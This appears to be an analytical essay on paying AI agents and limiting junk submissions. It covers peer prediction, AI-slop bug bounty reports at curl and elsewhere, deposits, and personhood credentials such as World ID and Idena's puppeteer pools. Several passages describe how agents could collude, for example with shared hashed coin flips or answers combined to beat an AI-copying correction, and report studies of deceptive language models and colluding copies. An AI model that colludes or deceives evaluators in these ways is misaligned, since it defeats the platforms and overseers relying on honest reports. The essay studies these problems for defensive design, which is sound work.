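This matters for payments because agents may agree more when they skim than when they work carefully. Suppose careful work costs 7 cents per item, perhaps because the agent has to run a program and test it, while skimming is free. Two careful reports agree 80% of the time, two skims by the same model agree 95% of the time, and a skim agrees with a careful report 70% of the time. If every reporter says "good" 60% of the time, reports on different items agree 52% of the time. After subtracting the cost of effort, a reporter earns:

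| | Partner works carefully | Partner skims |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter works carefully | $0.21 | $0.11 |
| Reporter skims | $0.18 | $0.43 |

A reporter does best by working carefully if everyone else does. But once more than about 9% of reporters skim, skimming pays better, so everyone has a reason to switch. This can happen without a conspiracy, because the agents' owners only have to notice that a cheaper setting earns more.

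### Why peer prediction can be worse than spot checks alone

A better formula would not reliably solve this unless the platform knew in advance what careful reports look like. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider reporters who can choose between a careful judgement and a glance. Suppose a payment rule pays more for careful judgements because of how they agree with each other. On another platform, the two patterns of agreement could be swapped, so that glances agree the way careful judgements did on the first. The rule uses only the reports, so it would pay more for glances there. Glancing also takes no effort, so everyone would be better off glancing.

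Peer prediction also makes the platform's spot checks less effective. If the other reporters are still glancing, a reporter who switches to careful work loses the money earned by agreeing with them. This is why the previous section's example needed far more checks with peer prediction than with flat pay.

However, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown set a strict standard for this comparison by requiring the checks to make honesty at least as attractive as the best coordinated alternative. If reporters start out honest and cannot find that alternative, peer prediction may work without any checks. Those conditions are harder to rely on when agents share a model or an owner.

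### Peer prediction between language models

Researchers have had some success using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model by how much its answer helps to predict another model's answer. A third model, the "expert", estimates the probability of the second model's answer before and after reading the first model's. The first model's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability, so it is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the probability doubles and about −0.69 if it halves.

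The researchers prompted some models to answer honestly and others to deceive, then tested whether small expert models could tell them apart. When an ordinary AI judge rated deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, its ratings were worse than random guesses. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. An expert with 360 million parameters (a measure of a model's size) scored the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions.

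Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and its prediction improves a lot after an honest answer and worsens a lot after a misleading one. Stronger experts did worse in some tests. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores correlated slightly negatively with whether answers were correct. Average scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 across mathematics topics, but −0.56 for general knowledge.

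The method also worked for training. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters.

However, their proofs cover only models that deceive alone, not groups that collude. In one test with four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two of the copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher, so a deceptive majority does not always win. But the deceptive copies each followed a prompt to deceive, whereas a principal could coordinate its accounts' answers.

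Chen, Zhu and colleagues used Kong's determinant payment in their Peer Elicitation Games. One model writes answers, and three judge models label them right or wrong. Each judge has about 7 billion parameters and a different base model. The judges adjust their labels over ten rounds to increase their payments, and the answering model learns from their majority vote.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the majority vote was 87.0% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the best of the other methods tested. Part of this gain came from improving weak judges, one of which rose from 57.2% to 86.2%. The vote was about four points above the best judge's original score of 82.9%. On MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, the vote reached 70.7%, eight points above the best judge's original score.

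The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying the judges run separately. But the evidence on correlated errors suggests that separate models often make the same mistakes, so the accuracy results are more convincing than the proof's guarantee.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used only one model, which they trained not to give in to users who pressed a wrong view. They sampled several answers to each question, had the model predict the other answers for each sample, and used Prelec's truth serum as the reward. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

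Similarity between reporters was useful here because Prelec's scheme assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs, and samples from one model do so automatically. But the reward can only bring out what the model already believes, so it would not correct a mistake that all the samples share.

### What carries over to strangers' agents

A developer who trains models with peer prediction decides how many models take part, which base models they use and whether they can communicate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the judges start close to honest behaviour and stay there, which a developer can arrange. A platform that pays strangers' agents has much less control, and the agents' owners profit if they find a way to fool the payment. So the accuracy gains from these experiments are weak evidence that the same payments would keep strangers' agents honest.

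Qiu and colleagues' scoring method may be more useful to platforms because it works on long written answers. A platform could use a small, cheap model to compare detailed reviews instead of reducing them to "good" or "bad". The platform would still need reports from agents with different owners, and Qiu and colleagues' finding about deceptive majorities would apply.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) designs payments for strangers who verify others' work on a blockchain. These verifiers have little reason to check carefully if hardly anybody cheats. The paper proposes a form of peer prediction that makes honest checking worthwhile even when observations are noisy and some participants are malicious. The result is theoretical, and tolerating some malicious participants gives little protection if one principal can cheaply run enough agents to form a majority.

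### Random pairing and diverse models

Pairing reporters at random can stop a principal's accounts from rewarding each other. If each item goes to two accounts and one principal owns a tenth of all accounts, only 1% of items will go to two of that principal's accounts. When one of its accounts is paired with an honest one, reporting a coin flip earns nothing on average, because the flip matches the honest report half the time whether or not the two accounts have the same item. But if the principal adds 1,000 accounts to a platform with 100 honest ones, 83% of items will go to two of its accounts. Random pairing therefore depends on accounts being expensive or limited in number.

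It also doesn't help when agents with separate owners share a model. A platform could try to pair agents that run on different models, but it usually has to take an owner's word for which model an agent uses.

Even real diversity among models may not be enough. In the skimming example, a careful reporter earns 11 cents when paired with a skimmer. For careful work to pay at least as much as skimming when everyone else skims, the models' skims could agree no more than 63% of the time, which is only 11 percentage points above the rate for unrelated items.

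### Subtracting what a cheap AI answer would reveal

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied human workers who secretly let an AI model answer for them. In their remedy, the platform first gets a model's quick answer to each item. When it compares two workers' reports on different items, it uses only items with the same quick answer. Workers who copied that answer agree on those different items as often as on the same item, so they score zero. Workers who notice something the model missed can still earn a positive score.

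The researchers tested this on real workers' labels, replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4's answers, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. In data about which of two AI answers people preferred, a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. The advantage was much smaller for labels of toxic comments, 91% compared with 89%.

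The method works best if the platform uses the same model as the cheats. If the platform doesn't know which model that is, it can calculate a score for each likely model and use the lowest. Quick answers for half the items were usually enough to beat the ordinary method. But even two separate answers from the same model still showed some agreement after this correction, so a small reward for copying may remain.

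More careful cheating can also get round it. A worker could do the job honestly, then report "yes" if either their own answer or the AI's was "yes". Zhang and colleagues show that combining answers in this way can sometimes earn more than reporting honestly. They think lazy workers are unlikely to do this, since it saves no effort, but an agent could easily do it if its owner wanted to distort the results.

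The coin flip gets around the correction even more simply. If the principal adds a secret password to each description before hashing it, the platform cannot reproduce the flips and so cannot subtract the agreement they create.

The study also treats human judgement as the standard, and its human workers knew things the models did not. When every reporter is an AI agent, careful work may add less beyond what a quick answer from a similar model provides, so the platform would have less to reward.

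### How often to check

Spot checks work against a secret coin because the evaluator does not know it either. Suppose each account submits reports in batches of 100, and the platform compares ten randomly chosen reports per batch with a trusted evaluator's before paying. The penalty for matching the evaluator on five or fewer is the loss of all pay for the batch. Honest reports match 80% of the time and coin flips 50%. In the worst case, where the platform always pairs the principal's accounts with each other, the averages for each account are:

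| | Honest work | Shared coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-prediction pay before checks | $28.00 | $50.00 |
| Chance of losing it | 3.3% | 62.3% |
| Pay after checks | $27.08 | $18.85 |
| Cost of effort | $7.00 | $0 |
| Profit | $20.08 | $18.85 |

With this penalty, checking 10% of reports is enough to make honest work more profitable than coin flips. Judging an account on ten reports together also protects honest reporters, who would often lose money if the platform fined them for every mismatch. If the platform paid a flat $28 per batch and made the same ten checks, honest work would earn the same, but coin flips would earn only $10.55. In this example, peer prediction makes cheating more attractive than a flat fee does, without paying honest reporters more.

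The evaluator must not be prone to the same errors as the reporters. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) warns that AI evaluators can be biased when they share an architecture or training data with the models they judge. An evaluator that runs on the same model as the reporters might approve mistakes that it would also make. For a program or a calculation, running a test is safer than relying on another model's opinion.

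A platform should also check some items on which every agent agrees. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions for which eight AI answers were identical. Between 13% and 22% of these answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on a fourth, much harder one. When the researchers asked again with evidence against the agreed answer, the majority answer changed in 14–27% of the cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3–6% of those where it had been correct. A platform could use this test to choose items for extra checks. It would still need random checks, because most of the wrong answers did not change.

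In the example, an account that reports coin flips still earns $18.85 per batch without doing any work, so a principal who can get accounts cheaply would want to run as many as possible. To remove that profit, the platform would have to withhold an account's pay each time it failed and also take just over $30 of the principal's own money. Honest reporters would lose an average of about $1 per batch to mistaken penalties. With flat pay, a $17 penalty would be enough.

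## Do deposits and fees keep out worthless submissions?

Spot checks save money because a platform can examine a few reports and use them to set everyone's pay. But some submissions need to be checked one by one. A bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws in software, has to read every report because any of them could describe a serious flaw.

The effort of preparing a submission used to keep the numbers down. Someone who needs a day to investigate and write up a suspected flaw will bother only if it is probably real, so the work discourages worthless reports much as a fee would. AI has removed most of that work, but somebody still has to check the reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl quotes the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of one large business application.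 The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws, or about 9 cents each. Reviewing them at half an hour apiece cost $128,000, or about $36 each.

### What job applications lost

The best measurements of this hidden fee come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The researchers had a language model score the applications from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job, and used click data to measure how long applicants had spent applying.

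Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants who spent longer on an application usually got a higher score. Workers hired with high-scoring applications were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, since raising the score by one standard deviation (a typical gap between applications) helped an applicant as much as asking for $25.67 less. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half, but even that much effort gave employers some useful information.

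In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes job applications. Applications written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all applications before ChatGPT, and the higher-scoring ones typically took less time to write. By spring 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only $14.85 to an applicant, and scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29, though AI may not explain all of the increase.

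Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but without any information from written applications. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation could not replace the applications, because ratings and everything else visible about a worker explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers were no worse off, since they also paid 5% less. The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, when employers still gave written applications some weight, though models have improved a lot since.

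Individual applicants still have good reason to use AI. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the same tool brought workers more callbacks and improved weaker writers' applications the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) concludes that language models make cover letters less informative. According to Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, however, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make skill easier to see under some conditions and harder under others.

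### The screening rule

A deposit can replace the lost effort. Suppose a programme pays a prize B for a valid report and returns the submitter's deposit D, but keeps the deposit if the report is invalid. Preparing the report costs c. If it has a probability p of being valid, the submitter expects to make

pB − (1 − p)D − c.

Submitting therefore pays only if

p ≥ (D + c)/(B + D).

When a report took a day's work worth $200 and the prize was $1,000, nobody gained by submitting one with less than a 20% chance of being valid. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the thresholds are:

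| Prize | Deposit | Lowest chance worth submitting |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | 0.01% |
| $1,000 | $5 | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | $100 | 9% |
| $100 | None | 0.1% |

Without a deposit, a report is worth submitting even if it has only a one in 10,000 chance of winning the prize. Cutting the prize by 90% raises that threshold only to one in 1,000 and removes most of the reward for good work. A $5 deposit raises the threshold more than that without changing the prize. Restoring the old 20% threshold would take a deposit of about $250.

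Honest researchers lose little to a deposit if they are usually right. Someone who is 90% sure of a finding expects to lose $10 of a $100 deposit, while someone with a 1% chance of being right expects to lose $99. A nonrefundable fee screens submissions about as well, since a $100 fee deters people with less than a 10% chance of being right, but it charges everyone the same amount whether or not they are right.

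Deposits and fees are especially useful when accounts cost little to create, because the platform doesn't need to know who is behind them. A thousand reports need a thousand deposits whether they come from one account or a thousand.

A sensible starting point for the deposit is the cost of a review. A $36 deposit would cover the review of each invalid report, and the threshold for a $1,000 prize would be about 3.5%.

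The rule assumes that submitters know their chances, which they often don't. The Ethereum Foundation said that AI agents find real flaws in its network's software but that most of their findings are false, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026). Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* quotes a security chief saying that even seasoned researchers are "sometimes getting led on by the agents". Someone who wrongly believes that a report has a 50% chance will readily deposit $100, and will be deterred only after losing a few deposits.

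### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is a free program that transfers data in phones, cars, televisions and much else, with perhaps 30 billion installations. It used to pay for reports of vulnerabilities, and its maintainers confirmed more than 15% of them. In 2025 that share fell below 5% as AI-written inventions arrived. One report that Stenberg shows in his slides described a crash in a function that did not exist, complete with made-up debugging output. He ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

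According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate by April, and the maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them. Almost all the reporters had used AI.

Removing the prize may not fully explain the drop in junk, because curl also changed where people sent reports. When the payments ended, it moved from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, and it returned to HackerOne on 1 March. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg says that submissions dropped substantially in between, and wonders whether the move was partly responsible.

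The AI tools were also getting better. When Stenberg informally asked other projects, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported similar trends, which curl's decision about its own bounty can't have caused. If losing the bounty had driven away people who were gambling on a prize, the number of reports to curl should have fallen, but it doubled.

Some evidence does suggest that prizes attract worthless submissions. Bugcrowd, a platform for paid programmes, saw submissions more than quadruple over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing. curl's unpaid reports were improving that same month. According to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting reports about its open-source products in October because invalid AI-generated ones had overwhelmed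 its reviewers. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) describes the halt to payments as temporary. These programmes cover different software and judge reports by different standards, so the comparison with curl is only suggestive. I can't rule out a role for money, but better tools could account for most of curl's recovery.

Reporters can earn recognition as well as cash. A confirmed flaw gets a number in the public CVE catalogue, which credits whoever found it. One reporter appealed to the catalogue's administrators after curl refused to issue a number for a minor bug, and the dispute lasted from February to June 2026.

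Since April, curl's problem has been the volume of reports. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* in May that more than one report was arriving per day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports so that they could rest, which Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls possibly the project's best decision in a long while. By late October about ten reports were arriving per day, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared, although all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI. On 26 October, curl began handling all but the most serious flaws in public, in the hope that outsiders would share the work (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

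A deposit would do little about this kind of overload. In November, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities that its AI scanner had found. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were real bugs but posed no meaningful security risk, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards. With a $1,000 prize and a $100 deposit per report, the batch would have earned $5,000 in prizes and lost $4,000 in deposits, so it would still have been worth sending. Most of the lost deposits would have been for reports that helped curl fix something.

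### Programmes that charge

The bounty programme run by Decred, a cryptocurrency project, received ten times as many reports in April 2026 as a year earlier. Decred said that the valid ones were still worth the trouble (Decred's *Program Delays*, 2026), but five weeks later it suspended the programme until it had some protection against spam (Decred, 2026). The programme reopened in July with a $5 deposit, which Decred returns for valid reports and may return for mistaken ones made in good faith (Decred's *Bounty Program Resumes*, 2026).

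Decred's $5 deposit is small next to its prizes, which its *Hall of Fame* page lists as up to $500 for the least serious findings and up to $30,000 for critical ones. If preparing a report costs 10 cents, the deposit deters reports with less than about a 1% chance of winning a $500 prize, but for a $30,000 prize that threshold falls to less than 0.02%. A flat deposit therefore screens worst where the prize is largest. To reach 1% for critical reports, Decred would need to ask for about $300. It could base the deposit on the severity the reporter claims, which would also discourage exaggeration.

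The Ethereum Foundation gives no refunds. A reporter has to "burn" a small amount of the network's currency, which destroys it. The foundation's published instructions for AI agents also require a working demonstration of the flaw in every report. The foundation's top prize is $1,000,000 (Ethereum Foundation), so a 1% threshold for critical reports would require a payment of about $10,000.

HackenProof, a bounty platform, lets each programme set its own submission fee. According to its *Report Submission Requirements*, the platform refunds the fee if the programme pays a bounty or if someone else had already reported the same flaw. The refund for duplicates matters more now that many people run similar tools on the same code, because a reporter can find a real flaw and still not be the first to report it. In its audits, HackenProof keeps the fee regardless.

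Before-and-after figures do not seem to be public for any of these charges. They would also be hard to interpret, because Decred tightened its rules when it introduced the deposit, and Ethereum's requirement of a working demonstration may deter more people than the payment does.

Other programmes have stopped offering prizes. The committee that funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash closed its bounty, citing curl's experience, and said it could not keep rewarding a "disclosure lottery" (ZCG, in *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*). One forum member replied that people who find flaws might now exploit or sell them instead. A deposit avoids that risk because the prize stays in place.

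### Who should keep a lost deposit?

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), written before curl's bounty ended, Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee for submissions. He thought it would probably reduce worthless reports, but found it a rather hostile step for an open-source project that wants anyone to be able to contribute. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the fee, and he expected handling payments to be painful.

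Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, thinks worthless bug reports are a bad enough problem to justify requiring deposits. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, he says his company has spent significant engineering time on such reports. He suggests that even a $100 deposit would make a large difference, with refunds for anyone who made an earnest mistake.

Those refunds could undo much of the benefit, since AI can make a careless report look earnest. If a programme returned the deposit for 90% of invalid reports, a $100 deposit would deter people no more than a $10 one, and the threshold for a $1,000 prize would fall from 9% to 1%. Cohen recognises that people would argue about what counts as earnest. If these disputes became too burdensome, he would charge a fee and leave refunds to the programme's discretion.

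Cohen also warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects full of security holes, collect the deposits and never pay a prize. Even an honest programme gains a little money each time it rejects a report. A reader of Cohen's post suggested removing that gain by giving forfeited deposits to charity. Ethereum burns the payment, which also removes the gain. With either approach, the money no longer pays for reviews.

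### Postage for e-mail

E-mail had the same problem long before AI. A spammer can profit from one reply in many thousands because each message costs almost nothing to send. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed making senders spend computing time on each message. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle specific to the message and its recipient, and the recipient's computer could check the solution almost instantly. If the puzzle took ten seconds, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day.

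In reply, Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) calculated the puzzle difficulty needed to make spam unprofitable and the difficulty needed to restrain spammers who use hijacked computers. The two were similar. But data from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual volume of mail.

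If every message required the ten-second puzzle, a club sending a newsletter to 100,000 members from one computer would need more than 11 days. A criminal with 1,000 hijacked machines could send 8.6 million messages a day, and other people would pay for the electricity. Puzzles in a bug bounty would have a similar weakness, because they would require the same work for good and bad reports and cost least for whoever has the cheapest computing.

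Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed a bond instead, in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004). The sender puts up a sum that the recipient can keep after reading the message. A friend expects to get the money back, while a spammer expects to lose it, so the bond uses what senders already know about whether their messages are welcome.

They show that a bond the recipient can keep sometimes leaves recipients better off than a free, perfect spam filter. Suppose an advertiser would gain $1 from reaching someone who values the lost time at 10 cents. A perfect filter would block the message. With a 20-cent bond instead, the advertiser sends it, the recipient keeps the money, and both gain.

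Recipients can keep a bond without giving a reason, which avoids arguments about whether a submission was sincere. A recipient who always keeps the money will stop hearing from people worth hearing from. An established bounty programme would have a similar reason to be fair, but a fake one would not care about losing good submitters.

Van Alstyne later helped Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) test a related pledge in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, an experiment on deceptive advertising with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. They report that having sellers stake money on their claims limited deception. Like a deposit, the money backs a particular claim instead of a long-lived reputation. But sellers usually know whether their advertisements are true, whereas many bug reporters are guessing, so the experiment is better evidence that pledges deter lies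 than that they deter speculative reports.

### Limits that cost reporters no money

A programme can also penalise worthless reports without taking payments. According to another reader of Cohen's post, Sherlock, a platform for security contests, pays researchers only if they have at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. Each invalid report therefore puts a researcher's reward for the valid ones at risk.

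Someone with many accounts could spread speculative reports among them, but the requirement for two valid findings makes this less useful. They would do best to send nine reports from each account, since two valid reports out of nine is still more than 20%. With a $1,000 prize per finding, a cost of 10 cents per report and free accounts, submitting is profitable only if each report has at least a 0.36% chance of being valid. That is almost as strict as a $5 deposit. The requirement hurts newcomers, because someone who finds a single genuine flaw earns nothing.

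Under changes GitHub made in July 2026, its public programme pays $250 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while researchers with a good record can join an invitation-only programme that pays $1,000 and at least $30,000 for the same kinds of flaw. One critical finding or seven minor ones are enough to qualify. The lower public prizes do little by themselves to deter worthless reports, because if a report costs 10 cents, a one in 2,500 chance of winning $250 is enough to cover it.

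GitHub also limits newcomers to four submissions until they establish a record. This restrains a person with one account, but if accounts cost 50 cents each, a principal could open 1,000 for $500 and send 4,000 reports.

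## Does limiting each person to one account solve the problem?

If nobody could open a second account, GitHub's limit of four submissions for newcomers would be much stricter, and ordinary voting and the random pairing of reporters would be safer. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the same system. Somebody has to check that evidence, so proof of personhood depends on the kind of trusted authority that Douceur thought unavoidable.

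### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without showing which person. It relies on two things AI cannot do, which are turning up in the physical world and breaking strong cryptography. One way to build it has five steps:

1. **Enrolment.** A person applies to an issuer, such as a government or a company. The person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key.
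2. **Duplicate check.** The issuer checks that the person has not already had a credential from it. It can compare passport or tax numbers, or scans of an iris or palm. It can also ask existing members to vouch for the applicant, but someone with several circles of friends might then get several credentials.
3. **Issue.** The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys. It can record that somebody has used a passport without recording which key they received.
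4. **Proof.** When the person joins a service, the phone proves that it holds the secret key for something on the list, without revealing which entry. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
5. **A separate name for each service.** The phone combines the secret key with the service's name to calculate a code, called a nullifier.

Suppose Maria's code on a freelance marketplace is 7F3A. If she applies for a second account, her phone produces the same code, and the marketplace refuses her. On a review site her code is C21E. The two companies and the issuer cannot connect the codes, even if they pool their records. A ban from the marketplace therefore lasts, but it does not apply on the review site.

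Credentials also have to expire or require the holder to prove themselves again, because otherwise a buyer could use one indefinitely.

If a service accepts credentials from three issuers, Maria may be able to open three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power, and a person can do far less damage with three accounts than with a hundred. A service can reduce the number of people who hold several credentials by choosing issuers with different members, such as states that each enrol only their own residents.

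### World ID and its tools for agents

The largest system of this kind is World ID, formerly Worldcoin, which enrols people by scanning their irises and had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, but the group says it does not endorse any particular system.

World has since extended the idea to AI agents. In July 2026 its foundation raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and agents (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026). In September it released an open-source toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs on phones (McConvey, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, 2026). In October it announced a package for banks that combines the World ID app, a version for Zoom calls and AgentKit,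 its toolkit for agents. FinWave Japan (2026), a financial news site, reports that the package covers dealings involving agents.

*Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) mentions related products from two other companies, Token's fingerprint authentication for agents and Proof's signed authorisations. Showing that a person approved an agent's action helps against impostors, but it doesn't by itself limit how many accounts that person has.

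### What it costs to borrow a person

A credential does not abolish extra identities. It gives them a price, which is whatever somebody will accept to rent theirs out.

Suppose a platform pays $20 to each verified person who joins, and a principal can rent credentials for $5 each. The principal makes $15 on each credential, or $15,000 on a thousand. If the platform required a phone check instead, at the average US price of 26 cents, the profit would be $19.74 per account. Requiring the credential makes each extra identity about 19 times as expensive, but the fraud is still profitable. If the platform cut the reward to $4, the principal would lose $1 on each rental.

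People might take $5 when they could claim $20 themselves because they haven't heard of the offer or can't turn the reward into local currency. If everyone knew about the $20, competition would push the rental price towards it. The principal's profit would shrink, but the platform would still be paying $20 each for people with no interest in using it.

People who never planned to use a platform also lose little by renting out their credential for it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, if a service lets one credential verify many accounts. They argue that a strict limit makes credentials scarcer and gives people more to lose by selling their only one. That is a good argument about selling the whole credential, but someone who rents out their place on a single marketplace can still use the credential everywhere else.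 Because their names on different platforms can't be linked, a ban from that marketplace won't affect their other accounts.

Repeating the check makes renting more expensive. If the platform paid the $20 in four monthly instalments and required a check for each, an owner who charged $5 per check would use up the whole reward. Honest members would also have to go through four checks.

AI agents could make it cheaper to find thousands of willing people, remind them of their checks and pay them, though they don't reduce the amount each person will accept. The supply of willing people is still limited, unlike the supply of software accounts, so a principal may have to offer more after the first few hundred.

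### Idena's puppeteers

The most detailed record of what happens when people can earn money by proving they are unique comes from Idena, a blockchain that started in August 2019. Its founders wanted each person to have one vote and one reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces its history up to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

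Idena used a test instead of documents or scans. Every one to three weeks, all participants took it at the same moment, with two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures that told a story in one order but not in another. Because everyone took the test at once, hardly anybody could pass it for more than one account. The researchers put the limit at two or, very rarely, three accounts, though they base this on anecdotes. Bots failed to create fake accounts in the period studied, but today's models might well solve such puzzles.

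Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the stake, which ended the account's verified status. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could do this right after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Renting accounts replaced selling them. Operators, or "puppeteers", recruited people to take the tests and controlled the accounts. Some gave recruits modified software that hid the secret key. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, and an Indonesian operator later had over 1,400 paid accounts. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part.

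An account usually earned $2 to $14 per round for 15 to 30 minutes of work. The recruits' share of that reward is mostly unknown. At the median hourly wages the researchers use ($2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia), an operator could pay a recruit about $1.09 or $0.36 for half an hour and keep most of the reward.

Warnings on the test screens did little to alert recruits. In March 2021 Idena tried to make the pools visible by letting accounts join them officially. Each pool had only one vote, but its operator could now run it from one computer, so pools became cheaper to run as well as visible. Between June 2021 and May 2022, independent accounts fell from 62% of the network to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%.

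The researchers found that 23 entities ran the 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. By May 2022, they controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of rewards. Three of these entities controlled 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

Operators' control of the accounts is fairly well established, because accounts in the same pool joined or closed together and sent their money to the operator. It is harder to show that the people behind the accounts were exploited, since some may have chosen to hand over their keys for convenience. As evidence against this, the researchers cite the lack of advertising for such a service and of customer complaints. Operators with about 14% of accounts also confirmed paying people to take the tests.

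### Idena's move to stakes

The rule of one vote per pool gave independent accounts about 89% of the votes, although they were only 27% of the network. Their owners used these votes to change how Idena paid people. From May 2022, rewards depended partly on an account's stake, but grew less than proportionally with it.

Suppose rewards follow the square root of the stake (the exact formula may differ). A member who stakes $100 earns 10 shares. A puppeteer who cashes out regularly and leaves $1 in each of 500 accounts earns one share per account. The total of 500 shares is 50 times what the member earns, compared with 500 times under equal rewards. The puppeteer would have to lock up $50,000 to earn 10 shares on every account. Recruits would then have some power over that money, because Idena destroys an account's stake if its owner misses enough tests.

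Like other square-root formulas, this one would reward people for splitting their stake across several accounts if they could open accounts freely. Idena therefore still needs the test to limit each person to one account, but staking makes it less profitable to pay other people to take the test.

Ohlhaver and colleagues say the change shifted incentives away from puppeteering but created other problems, which they leave to a later essay. Two of the three largest networks of pools had closed by August 2023. The new rules may have caused the closures, but Idena's token had also been losing value, which made every pool less profitable.

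### What verified accounts sell for

The best data on the price of extra identities cover phone verification, which is much weaker than proof of personhood. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks prices daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. As well as the country averages described earlier, the University of Cambridge gives averages by platform:

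| Platform | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

A Japanese phone verification costs $4.93, about as much as the rented credential in the $20 example. That price protects a platform only if it requires Japanese numbers, because a fraudster can otherwise use a number from a country where verification is cheaper. Supply doesn't stop fraudsters either, since vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and Britain.

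Accounts that platforms trust more can cost much more. DomainTools found a shop selling Google Ads "agency" accounts, advertised as highly trusted, for £5 to €300.

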